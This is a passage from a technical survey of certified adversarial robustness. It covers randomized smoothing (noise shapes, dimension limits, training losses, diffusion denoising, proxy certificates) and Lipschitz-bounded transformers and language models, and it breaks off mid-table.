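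These figures still compare well with more recent results. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 37% here, though its certificates have no sampling error and don't need thousands of evaluations per image.

Increasing σ enlarges the radius through the factor σ, but stronger noise also hides more of the image, which lowers pA and shrinks the radius. The best σ therefore depends on the radius of interest. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 gave 83% clean accuracy and certified nothing at radius 0.5, while σ = 1.00 gave 47% clean accuracy and still certified 14% at radius 1.5. With extremely strong noise, g would return nearly the same class everywhere. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a constant classifier gets a certificate at every input but has low accuracy.

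The best σ also differs from image to image, but a program can't simply choose it for each input. The proof assumes the same σ at the original and altered inputs, and an attacker's change might lead the program to choose a different one. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the theorem still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice within a radius, and a second to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their error probabilities add up.

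This took about 60% more computation per prediction than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods of varying the noise. Sun and colleagues also report gains on ImageNet, the largest being 17.1% at radius 1.0.

### How smoothing can shrink a class

Averaging over noise favours classes that occupy a lot of space around an input. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number as input and returns class −1 between −t and t and class 1 everywhere else. If t is less than 0.674σ, fewer than half the noisy copies fall between −t and t even when the input is 0, so the smoothed classifier never returns class −1.

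Cohen and colleagues constructed this example to show that their certified radius can be far too small. When t is just below the threshold, class 1 has just over half the probability at the centre, so the certified radius is close to zero, although the smoothed prediction is the same everywhere.

With two classes, smoothing cannot enlarge a convex class region. A line or plane separates any point outside the region from the region itself, so more than half of that point's noisy copies fall outside the region. The negative class in the example network has a convex region, which is why the boundary moved away from A. At σ = 3, only 46% of the noisy copies of B land in that region, so the smoothed classifier changes B's class from negative to positive, and a certificate at B would apply to the changed prediction.

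These constructions prove that the effect is possible. They don't measure how often it removes or shrinks classes in trained image classifiers.

### Matching the noise to the norm

Gaussian noise naturally gives ℓ2 certificates because it is equally strong in every direction. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out which noise suits other norms. For ℓ1 attacks, where the sum of the absolute changes is limited, the best shape for the noise distribution is a cube.

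The certificate for the cube has a short derivation. Draw the noise in each coordinate uniformly from −λ to λ. Moving the centre by r along one coordinate takes a fraction r/(2λ) of the cube outside its old position, and an ℓ1 change of total size r can't take out more. The probability of class A therefore falls by at most r/(2λ). It stays above ½ as long as

r < 2λ(pA − ½).

On ImageNet at ℓ1 radius 2, uniform noise gave 42% certified accuracy, compared with 26% for Laplace noise, the previous best choice. Against ℓ2 changes, none of the alternatives tested beat Gaussian noise. For ℓ∞, the ideal shape for the noise is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from but close to a sphere in high dimensions. This fits the ℓ∞ experiments, where spherically symmetric noise did better than cubic noise. The optimality theorem applies only to inputs where pA is just above ½, so much of the evidence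 for other inputs is experimental.

### Why certified ℓ∞ radii shrink as inputs grow

As with Lipschitz certificates, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees only R/√d in ℓ∞ for an input with d values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. The largest radius in the ImageNet table, 3.0, therefore guarantees only about 2/255 in ℓ∞. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies requires σ of at least 3.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

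Three groups asked in 2020 whether other noise could avoid the factor √d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each coordinate from one symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. They used a base classifier that adds up all the input values and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, but changing every value by t moves the sum by td. A change of about σ/√d per value is therefore enough to alter the majority. The exact result is that no certified ℓ∞ radius can exceed

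σ/(2√(2d)) · [1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB].

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 2.7/255, and this limit is 8.1/255. The radius could therefore improve by at most a factor of three, and this factor doesn't grow with d. Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter limit for a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise when pA is close to 1. Uniform noise is the best choice for ℓ1, but its ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/d and stays below 0.08/255 in the same example, whatever pA is.

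*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including noise correlated between pixels. If a distribution certifies ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier whose top two probabilities differ by more than some gap, then shifting the noise by any change within that radius must leave its distribution almost the same. The ℓ∞ box of radius ε contains at least d/2 perpendicular changes of ℓ2 length ε√d, and the noise has to be wide along all of them. The noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels.

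Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal. This is true of how the required noise grows with d, but the constants in their bound and in Gaussian smoothing differ widely. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image and a gap of 0.5, their bound requires noise with a standard deviation of at least about 0.6 per value, while Gaussian smoothing needs 18.

The result by Yang and colleagues holds even when the noise varies arbitrarily from one input to another. Any useful scheme that relies only on class probabilities can certify an ℓ∞ radius of at most order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and its ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii can't grow with d. A scheme is useful here if, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier can still tell them apart through the noise.

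They call this condition very mild, but it is strict for large images. Two images at ℓ∞ distance 1 may differ in only one pixel, and a classifier of photographs doesn't need to distinguish them. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks of pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one, which divides both the noise's standard deviation and √d by 4. Noise can therefore grow in proportion to √d without hiding the image's coarse content, and the certified ℓ∞ radius then stays roughly the same.

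Higher resolution alone therefore doesn't make ℓ∞ certification hopeless, but certification is already very difficult for small images. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best certified accuracy in the 2019 experiments was 14% at the smaller ℓ2 radius of 1.5.

### Using more information or restricting the inputs

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) says that the dimension results make smoothing look "doomed" for high-dimensional problems. But these results all concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the given probabilities. Knowing more about the base classifier can rule out the worst half-space. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that measures many more statistics of the base classifier and certifies larger radii, but is about 100 times slower. Yang and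 colleagues also suggest using the structure of problems with many classes, since their theorem concerns problems with two. The limit still applies to current certificates, because they compare only the top two classes.

Another idea is to keep only some of the noisy copies, such as those that are plausible images or that the network classifies confidently. This usually raises the top class's share of the votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula still gives a correct radius from this share if the program keeps exactly the copies that fall in a fixed convex set. This is an ℓ2 radius, so it must still be divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ radius.

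For other filters, the usual radius can be wrong. In their counterexample, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the program keeps only copies below −1 or above 1, where the network is more than 90% confident. The two sides belong to different classes, so the boundary is at 0. At the input −0.1, the left class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the boundary is only 0.1 away. The proof fails because the share of copies that pass the filter changes as the input moves.

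Khilji and colleagues correct this by counting rejected copies in the total. The left class then has probability 0.184 and the right class 0.136, and the formula gives 0.1, the exact distance to the boundary. This correction works for any fixed filter, but the certified radius can be small if the filter rejects most copies. Another of their certificates can give a larger radius if the spread of the retained noise has a proven limit. For a filter that keeps two narrow bands, where the true distance is 0.1, this certificate gives at least 0.095 and the corrected count gives 0.041. They also tested a published confidence filter and found inputs whose label changed within the radius that the uncorrected formula gave.

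## Training and denoising for randomised smoothing

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useful only if the network classifies most noisy copies of an image correctly, which ordinary networks fail to do. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared smoothed networks with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The smoothed classifier was right on 63.4% of test images with noise training but only 8.4% with ordinary training, less than the 10% expected from random guessing. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%.

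Noise with σ = 0.5 is about twice the typical spread of pixel values in CIFAR-10. A network trained on clean images has never processed inputs this noisy, so its votes carry little information about the image.

### Four training losses

Write F(x)_y for the probability that the base network gives to the correct class y. Noise training, also called Gaussian augmentation, minimises

E[−log F(x + ξ)_y],

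usually with one random draw of the noise ξ per image and step. This loss treats every noisy copy separately, whereas the smoothed classifier depends on all the copies together. Suppose two copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Their average loss is 2.31, but the loss of the averaged probability, 0.5, is only 0.69. The first figure can never be below the second, so noise training minimises an upper bound on the loss of the averaged network.

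SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies adversarial training to the averaged network. For each image, it searches for the change δ of ℓ2 length at most ε that maximises

−log[(1/k)·Σᵢ F(x + δ + ξᵢ)_y],

where ξ₁ to ξₖ are k noise draws that stay fixed during the search. The network then trains on noisy copies of the altered image. An attack on the base network alone would look for a change that fools it without noise, which matters little to the smoothed classifier.

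MACER (Zhai and colleagues, 2020) needs no attack, because it puts the certified radius into the loss. Vote counts have no useful gradient, so it uses averaged probabilities instead. Let p_y be the average for the correct class and p_B the highest average among the others. The loss is

−log p_y + λ·(σ/2)·max(0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]),

with the second term only for images that the averaged network already classifies correctly. It rewards a larger radius up to a limit set by γ. Without a limit, the gradient would grow without bound as p_y approached 1.

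Jeong and Shin's consistency training (2020) penalises disagreement between noisy copies. If F̄ is the average of the network's probabilities over the k draws, it adds

λ·(1/k)·Σᵢ KL(F̄, F(x + ξᵢ)) + η·H(F̄)

to the noise-training loss. The first term is zero when every copy gets the same probabilities. H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, so the second term stops the network from agreeing on an uninformative answer.

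The extra computation depends on the number of noise draws k and, for SmoothAdv, the number of attack steps T. Here, a pass means running the network forward and backward once for one noisy image.

| Training method | Passes per image and step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency | k | 2 with two draws |
| MACER | k | 16 with 16 draws |
| SmoothAdv | k(T + 1) | 44 with four draws and ten attack steps |

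These losses train the base classifier so that the correct class gets more of the votes. The certification procedure stays the same and still requires sampling to establish the radius for each image.

### Denoising before classification

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier. A separate denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the input, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. Salman and colleagues got better results by training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's predictions than by training it only to reproduce the original pixels.

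Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that a ready-made diffusion model could serve as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise. At step t of that process, a clean image x has become

x_t = √a_t·x + √(1 − a_t)·ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. Dividing by √a_t gives the clean image plus noise of strength √((1 − a_t)/a_t). The method handles each noisy copy in three steps:

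1. Find the step t whose noise strength is closest to σ, which means a_t ≈ 1/(1 + σ²), and multiply the noisy copy by √a_t.
2. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the noise ε, subtract √(1 − a_t) times the estimate, and divide by √a_t.
3. Classify the resulting image.

Step 1 depends on the pixel scale. Many diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 on the usual 0 to 1 scale has σ = 1 on the model's scale, and the matching a_t is 0.5.

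A diffusion model normally removes noise over many small steps, but using one step is much faster. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that errors also accumulate over many steps, so the final image can differ substantially from the original.

The table compares the certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues reported on ImageNet with the 2019 results for noise training, taking the best σ at each radius.

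| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The gain falls from 22 percentage points at radius 0.5 to about one at radius 3, where SmoothAdv had reached 20%. With very strong noise, one denoising step cannot recover much of the image. Part of the gain at small radii comes from the classifier, a large vision transformer trained on more images than the 2019 ResNet-50.

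Results depend heavily on the set-up. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used the same kind of pipeline with σ = 0.5 and measured 59.4% accuracy at radius 0 and 51.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues reported 77.1% at radius 0 with the same σ, so the two pipelines probably differ in more than the choice of test images.

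### When denoised images differ from clean ones

The classifier in this pipeline learned from clean images but receives denoised ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues trace the difference to errors in the estimated noise. Substituting the formula for x_t into step 2 gives

denoised image = x + σ·(ε − estimated ε).

A diffusion model would recover the original image if it estimated the noise perfectly. But many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and a model trained to minimise squared error estimates their average, which loses detail.

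When 3,000 CIFAR-10 images were noised and then denoised, the distance between the original and denoised images grew with the noise level σ, both in ℓ2 and in a measure designed to reflect how different two images look to people. These distances measure the change in the classifier's inputs, but not how many of its predictions change as a result.

Their remedy is to train the classifier on the most harmful noise:

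min over φ of E[max over ε of −log f_φ(denoised image)_y],

where φ stands for the classifier's weights. The program searches for this noise with a method similar to PGD. Unlike SmoothAdv, it alters the noise and leaves the underlying image alone. Every attack step has to pass through both the denoiser and the classifier, but this still takes much less computation than retraining the diffusion model. Hedayatnia and colleagues report new best results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in certified accuracy and in average certified radius.

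### Why average certified radius is a poor score

The average certified radius (ACR) of a smoothed classifier is the mean certified radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

Chenhao Sun, Yuhao Mao, Mark Niklas Müller and Martin Vechev proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily high ACR. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier is right on 10% of images and gives the same answer for every noisy copy of an image. With σ = 2 and 100,000 copies per image, each correctly classified image gets a radius of 7.6, so the ACR is 0.76. The noise-trained network that Lin and colleagues tested has an ACR of roughly 0.5, judging by its certified accuracies. Researchers normally compare methods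 at the same σ, which makes this extreme case unlikely in practice.

The second argument applies at any fixed σ. The radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) rises slowly when pA is near one half and steeply when it is near 1. Take σ = 0.5 and ignore sampling error:

| Change in the correct class's probability | Change in radius |
|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.06 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 1.16 to 1.55 |

In the first row, the smoothed classifier starts to classify an image correctly. In the second, its confidence on an already easy image rises slightly, which adds six times as much to the ACR. A training method can therefore raise its ACR while losing accuracy on hard images.

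The four researchers found that existing training methods raised ACR in different ways, but all of them reduced robustness on hard inputs. They then built a training method that deliberately exploits ACR's weakness. It discards hard images, weights images by their approximate radius, and makes the network even more certain on easy images. The method achieved the best ACR on CIFAR-10 at the time, although it was not designed to make the network robust on the whole dataset.

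MACER's loss has a similar tendency, since its radius term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly. Measuring certified accuracy at several radii reveals the problem, because when the network gets more hard images wrong, certified accuracy falls at small radii even if it rises at large ones.

### Letting the noise vary with the input

A program that simply picks the σ with the largest radius for each input can produce false certificates, as a small example shows.

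Suppose a base classifier takes a single number and returns class −1 between −1 and 1 and class 1 everywhere else. For each input, the program uses either σ = 0.5 or σ = 1.5, whichever gives the larger radius. At the input 0, it uses σ = 0.5. Class −1 gets 95% of the votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.845. An attacker then moves the input to 0.8, where σ = 1.5 gives a radius of 0.23 and σ = 0.5 gives 0.20. The program therefore switches to σ = 1.5, and class 1 wins with 56% of the votes, so the prediction has changed inside the supposedly certified radius.

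Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022 that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, like the original one, allow σ to vary only slightly between inputs. The dual smoothing proof by Sun and colleagues instead uses the Lipschitz property of the smoothed probabilities, so σ needs to be constant only within the certified ball. In the example, the program keeps σ = 0.5 up to a distance of about 0.78 from 0, and this smaller distance is a valid radius.

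Two earlier methods kept σ constant within a region by storing regions and their σ values during testing. Each prediction therefore depended on which inputs had come before, and the methods could not process inputs in parallel. Dual smoothing avoids this storage by using a second smoothed network to choose σ.

To train the network that chooses σ, the program certifies each training image with every candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies for each. The σ with the largest radius becomes the label. This step usually takes the most computation, but it happens only once, before the network is trained. During testing, the network uses fixed noise at least as strong as the strongest candidate, so its own sampling cap doesn't limit the final radius. It can also send each image to one of several existing smoothed classifiers.

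### Fewer samples and the Laplace shortcut

Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes far too long for most applications. Voráček's confidence sequences (2024) let a program stop sampling as soon as it has enough evidence, and they keep the full guarantee because their bound remains valid whenever sampling stops. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this reduced certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image. Certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard procedure's at every radius they list.

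Lin and colleagues propose a much larger change, Laplace-bridged smoothing, which avoids running the network on noisy copies:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute the Jacobian of its last hidden layer.
2. Treat that layer as a linear function of the input, which makes the class scores under noise approximately Gaussian.
3. Approximate the resulting class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
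4. Draw 100,000 lists from it, count how often the top class comes first, and convert a lower bound on that share into a radius with the usual formula.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes little computation. The method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. It reduced the time for one network from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer.

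The reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 are also remarkably high, at 85.4% for radius 0 and 75.2% for radius 1, with σ = 0.5 and networks trained on clean images. But sampling showed that a smoothed network with the same kind of training classified only 8.4% of images correctly. The Laplace method's accuracies therefore cannot be those of the smoothed classifier that the theorem covers.

The lower bound in step 4 accounts for the finite number of draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the errors in steps 2 and 3. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian-based one when the scores vary little. They do not bound the error of the linear approximation, which can be large for noise as strong as σ = 0.5. They also did not test the certificates with attacks.

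The two-input example network shows how the linear step can fail. At B = (−1, 0), both ReLUs are inactive and the Jacobian is zero, so the linear approximation predicts no variation under noise. Every draw would get the same class, and with σ = 0.5 the method would certify a radius of about 1.9, although the true smoothed boundary is only about 1.4 from B. Until someone bounds this error, the figures are estimates and cannot count as certified accuracy.

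### Proxy certificates and their weaker promise

Zargarbashi and colleagues also replace most of the sampling, but they state and prove what is lost by doing so. Their standard procedure uses 50 noisy copies of the input to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. Their proxy replaces the 1,950 with a single noisy copy and approves the prediction if the network's confidence in that label exceeds a threshold.

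The threshold comes from a calibration set of a few hundred unlabelled inputs, on which the program runs the full certificate. An approval counts as a possible false approval if the full certificate did not certify that input. The program chooses the lowest threshold at which

(1 + possible false approvals)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where n is the number of calibration inputs, r the radius and α the tolerated rate.

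The right-hand side is stricter than α because an attacker can raise the chance of approval. By the smoothing theorem, a change of length r can raise a probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). For α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the calibration limit is 1.60% at radius 0.25 and 0.41% at radius 0.5. The second limit requires at least 244 calibration inputs, because with fewer, the added 1 in the formula is enough to exceed the limit.

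The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. The first figure in each pair is the share of images certified or approved, and the second is the share that were also classified correctly.

| ℓ2 radius | Full certificate | Proxy | Possible false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% / 56.1% | 56.1% / 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% / 53.6% | 46.3% / 41.7% | 1.3% |
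| 0.50 | 54.7% / 47.6% | 29.0% / 28.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% / 41.1% | none | none |

Including the label prediction, the number of passes falls from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies per input during calibration loses less than the basic proxy at larger radii. With the diffusion and transformer pipeline at radius 0.5, this variant approved 49.8% of images, compared with 37.5% for the basic proxy and 68.4% for the full certificate.

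The guarantee is that, averaged over future inputs and possible calibration sets, at most 5% of inputs will be both approved and open to a change of prediction within the radius. The rate for a single calibration set can be higher. In one test at radius 0, the measured rate was 5.79%.

Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a wrong certificate for each input separately. With the proxy, a particular image may get a false approval on nearly every run, as long as such images are rare, so repeating the test on that image does not help.

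The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If the proxy approved 29% of inputs, the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be false. Measured rates were lower but varied by class. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, 6% of approvals overall were not supported by the full certificate, with 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. Some of the images in these unsupported approvals may still be robust.

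The proof assumes that the clean inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. The guarantee holds even if an attacker alters each input in the worst possible way within the radius, but not if the attacker chooses which inputs arrive, for example by submitting only pictures of deer or by searching for images that the proxy wrongly approves. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where a limited number of errors is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

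In that second use, the program runs the full certificate only when the proxy rejects an input. This recovers the inputs that the proxy alone would lose, but it saves fewer passes and the proxy's false approvals remain. On ImageNet, the total number of passes fell by a factor of 3.8 at radius 0 and 1.3 at radius 0.5, where the proxy rejected three quarters of the images.

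## Transformers, language models and robot policies

Randomised smoothing works with any base classifier, including a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A Lipschitz certificate is harder to obtain because it needs a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer, and attention, the transformer's central layer, does not have one.

### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

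A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image) in a sequence as a vector. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. A standard layer computes the weights by taking dot products between transformed versions of the vectors. Softmax then turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. Two tokens with one number each, t and s, are enough to see why. With all trained weights set to 1, the output for the first token is

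(1 − w)·t + w·s, where w = 1/(1 + exp(t² − ts)).

At t = 0 both weights are ½, so the output is s/2. Its slope with respect to t is

½ + s²/4,

which is 25.5 for s = 10 and 2,500.5 for s = 100. In the second case, raising t from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 50 to almost 100. Since s can be as large as one likes, no constant limits the slope.

Attention can amplify small input changes because it multiplies one input by another. For inputs s and t, a change in t changes the score by s times as much, and the layer then multiplies the resulting change in weight by s again. Softmax does not cause this amplification. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's Lipschitz constant is ½ in every ℓp norm, and tests on attention scores came close to that limit, at 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3.

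Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this restriction as minor, because a finite set of possible inputs is always bounded. Kim and colleagues argue that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful, and that the range of each layer's inputs depends on the weights of the layers before it. If the two numbers in the example can be as large as R, the slope can reach ½ + R²/4. For vectors of bounded norm, the constant also grows with the square root of the number of tokens, according to a result cited in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026).

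### Replacing the dot product

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between the transformed vectors. A distant token then gets almost no weight, so its size no longer matters. In the two-token example, the slope with respect to t never exceeds about 1.3, whatever s is. The proof requires the layer to transform both vectors in each pair with the same matrix, which makes the layer less flexible.

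The resulting bound still grows with sequence length. For 1,000 tokens and attention heads of dimension 64, the ℓ2 bound for one layer is about 74 times a product of weight norms. If those norms equal 1, multiplying the bounds for ten such layers gives about 5 × 10¹⁸.

Kim and colleagues measured the drop in performance on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, by training small models to predict the next character. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) with a fixed learning rate. For the last row, they divided each attention layer by its ℓ∞ bound, which limits the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1.

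| Attention | 2 layers | 6 layers | 10 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.021 | 1.025 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| Distance | 1.168 | 1.023 | 1.019 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| Distance, constant at most 1 | 1.246 | 1.103 | 1.072 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

The Lipschitz-limited attention layers needed twice the depth to come close to the performance of ordinary dot-product attention. They also trained more stably, whereas the dot-product model failed to train with more than ten layers. Only the attention layers had a fixed Lipschitz limit, so these models have no robustness certificate.

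*LipsFormer* (2023) computes attention scores with cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. This keeps the scores bounded, but the direction of a very short vector can change abruptly. For single numbers, the cosine is the product of their signs, so it jumps when either number changes sign. Adding a small constant when dividing by the length smooths the jump. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official LipsFormer code sets such a constant to zero, which may leave the network without a finite Lipschitz bound.

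Normalisation layers have a similar problem. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation, which greatly amplifies differences between nearly equal values. Adding a small number such as 10⁻⁶ to the variance, as is usual, keeps the slope finite, but it can still reach about 1,000. LipsFormer's replacement, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean without dividing. Its Lipschitz constant is close to 1 before any learned scaling, but it doesn't bring the values to a standard size.

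*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1 when only the query, the token that attends to the others, changes. When the other tokens change, the proof guarantees a finite constant, but not necessarily 1.

### Certified vision transformers

Transformers can be compared directly with 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks on image classification. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, list results for CertViT, a 2023 method that uses distance-based attention. Their own network, LipShiFT, keeps the layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with a shift of some channels, much as LipNeXt later did. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255, both in per cent. The LiResNet in the table is the 2024 version with added dense layers.

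| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 41M to 91M | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT | 49M | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LipShiFT, generated data | 49M | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | not reported |
| LiResNet, generated data | 49M | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |

CertViT has slightly higher clean accuracy than LipShiFT, but its certified accuracy is far lower, and close to zero on Tiny ImageNet. LipShiFT, which has the better certificates, does not use attention. This fits Brau and colleagues' judgement that no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

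LipShiFT's certified figures also depend on how its code handles dropout. Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate. This is correct if the trained network also multiplies its activations by 1 − p. Most current software compensates for dropout during training instead. If LipShiFT's code does the same, the reduced constant would be too small and the certified radii too large.

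### Language models trained under a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained language models of up to 145 million parameters with an enforced limit on every weight matrix. They kept dot-product attention but divided its scores by the vector dimension d instead of √d. This makes the attention operation 1-Lipschitz when its inputs have norm at most 1, where the norm is the largest root mean square (RMS) of any token's values.

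To stop residual connections from raising the constant at every layer, they replaced the usual sum with a weighted average,

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

where N is the number of layers. This average is 1-Lipschitz if the block is.

After each training step, the program either rescales each weight matrix or reduces only its largest singular values, to keep its norm below a chosen limit. The Muon optimiser suits this approach because each of its updates has a known maximum spectral norm. Computing the final bound takes two passes through the layers, one to bound the size of the activations and another to combine the layers' Lipschitz constants.

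A model with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token with 60% accuracy on a small collection of Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the larger model may not have been well tuned.

The 145-million-parameter models trained on internet text. A weight limit of 1 gave a small bound, and higher limits gave better accuracy:

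| Model | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Matching the baseline therefore required four times as much training text and a bound too large to certify anything. Even a margin of 1,000 between the top two scores would give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶¹, far smaller than the precision with which a computer stores the inputs.

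The bound may be very loose. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But small activations on ordinary text do not limit how fast the output can change on other inputs, so this measurement does not prove a tighter bound.

Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attacks on small CIFAR-10 networks without attention. Two networks had the same clean accuracy of about 45% but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger ℓ2 perturbations. This result is empirical and does not show that the language models resist attacks.

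### What counts as a small change to a text

The smallest possible change to a text is one character, whereas an image can change by a tiny amount. A language model looks up each token's vector, or embedding, in a table, so replacing a token moves the input from one fixed point to another. A certified ball around an embedding may contain no other token's embedding, in which case the certificate covers no actual edit.

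In the model with a bound of 10, Newhouse and colleagues limit the embeddings to an RMS of 1. Two perpendicular embeddings of that size are √2 apart, so the bound allows the output scores to change by up to 14 in RMS when one replaces the other. The scores have an RMS of at most 8, because the program multiplies a final output of at most 1 by 8. The bound therefore can't certify even the most confident prediction against such a swap.

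Smoothing can certify edits directly if the noise hides words instead of adding numbers. Suppose a classifier receives a text of n words with all but k of them masked, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer over random choices of the k words. An attacker replaces r words. Whenever all r are masked, the classifier receives the same input as before. The share of votes for any class can therefore fall by at most

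1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. If the top class still has more than half the votes after this loss, no replacement of r words can change the answer.

For a text of 100 words, the top class needs more than the following share of the votes:

| Words left visible | 1 replacement | 3 replacements | 5 replacements | Most that can be certified |
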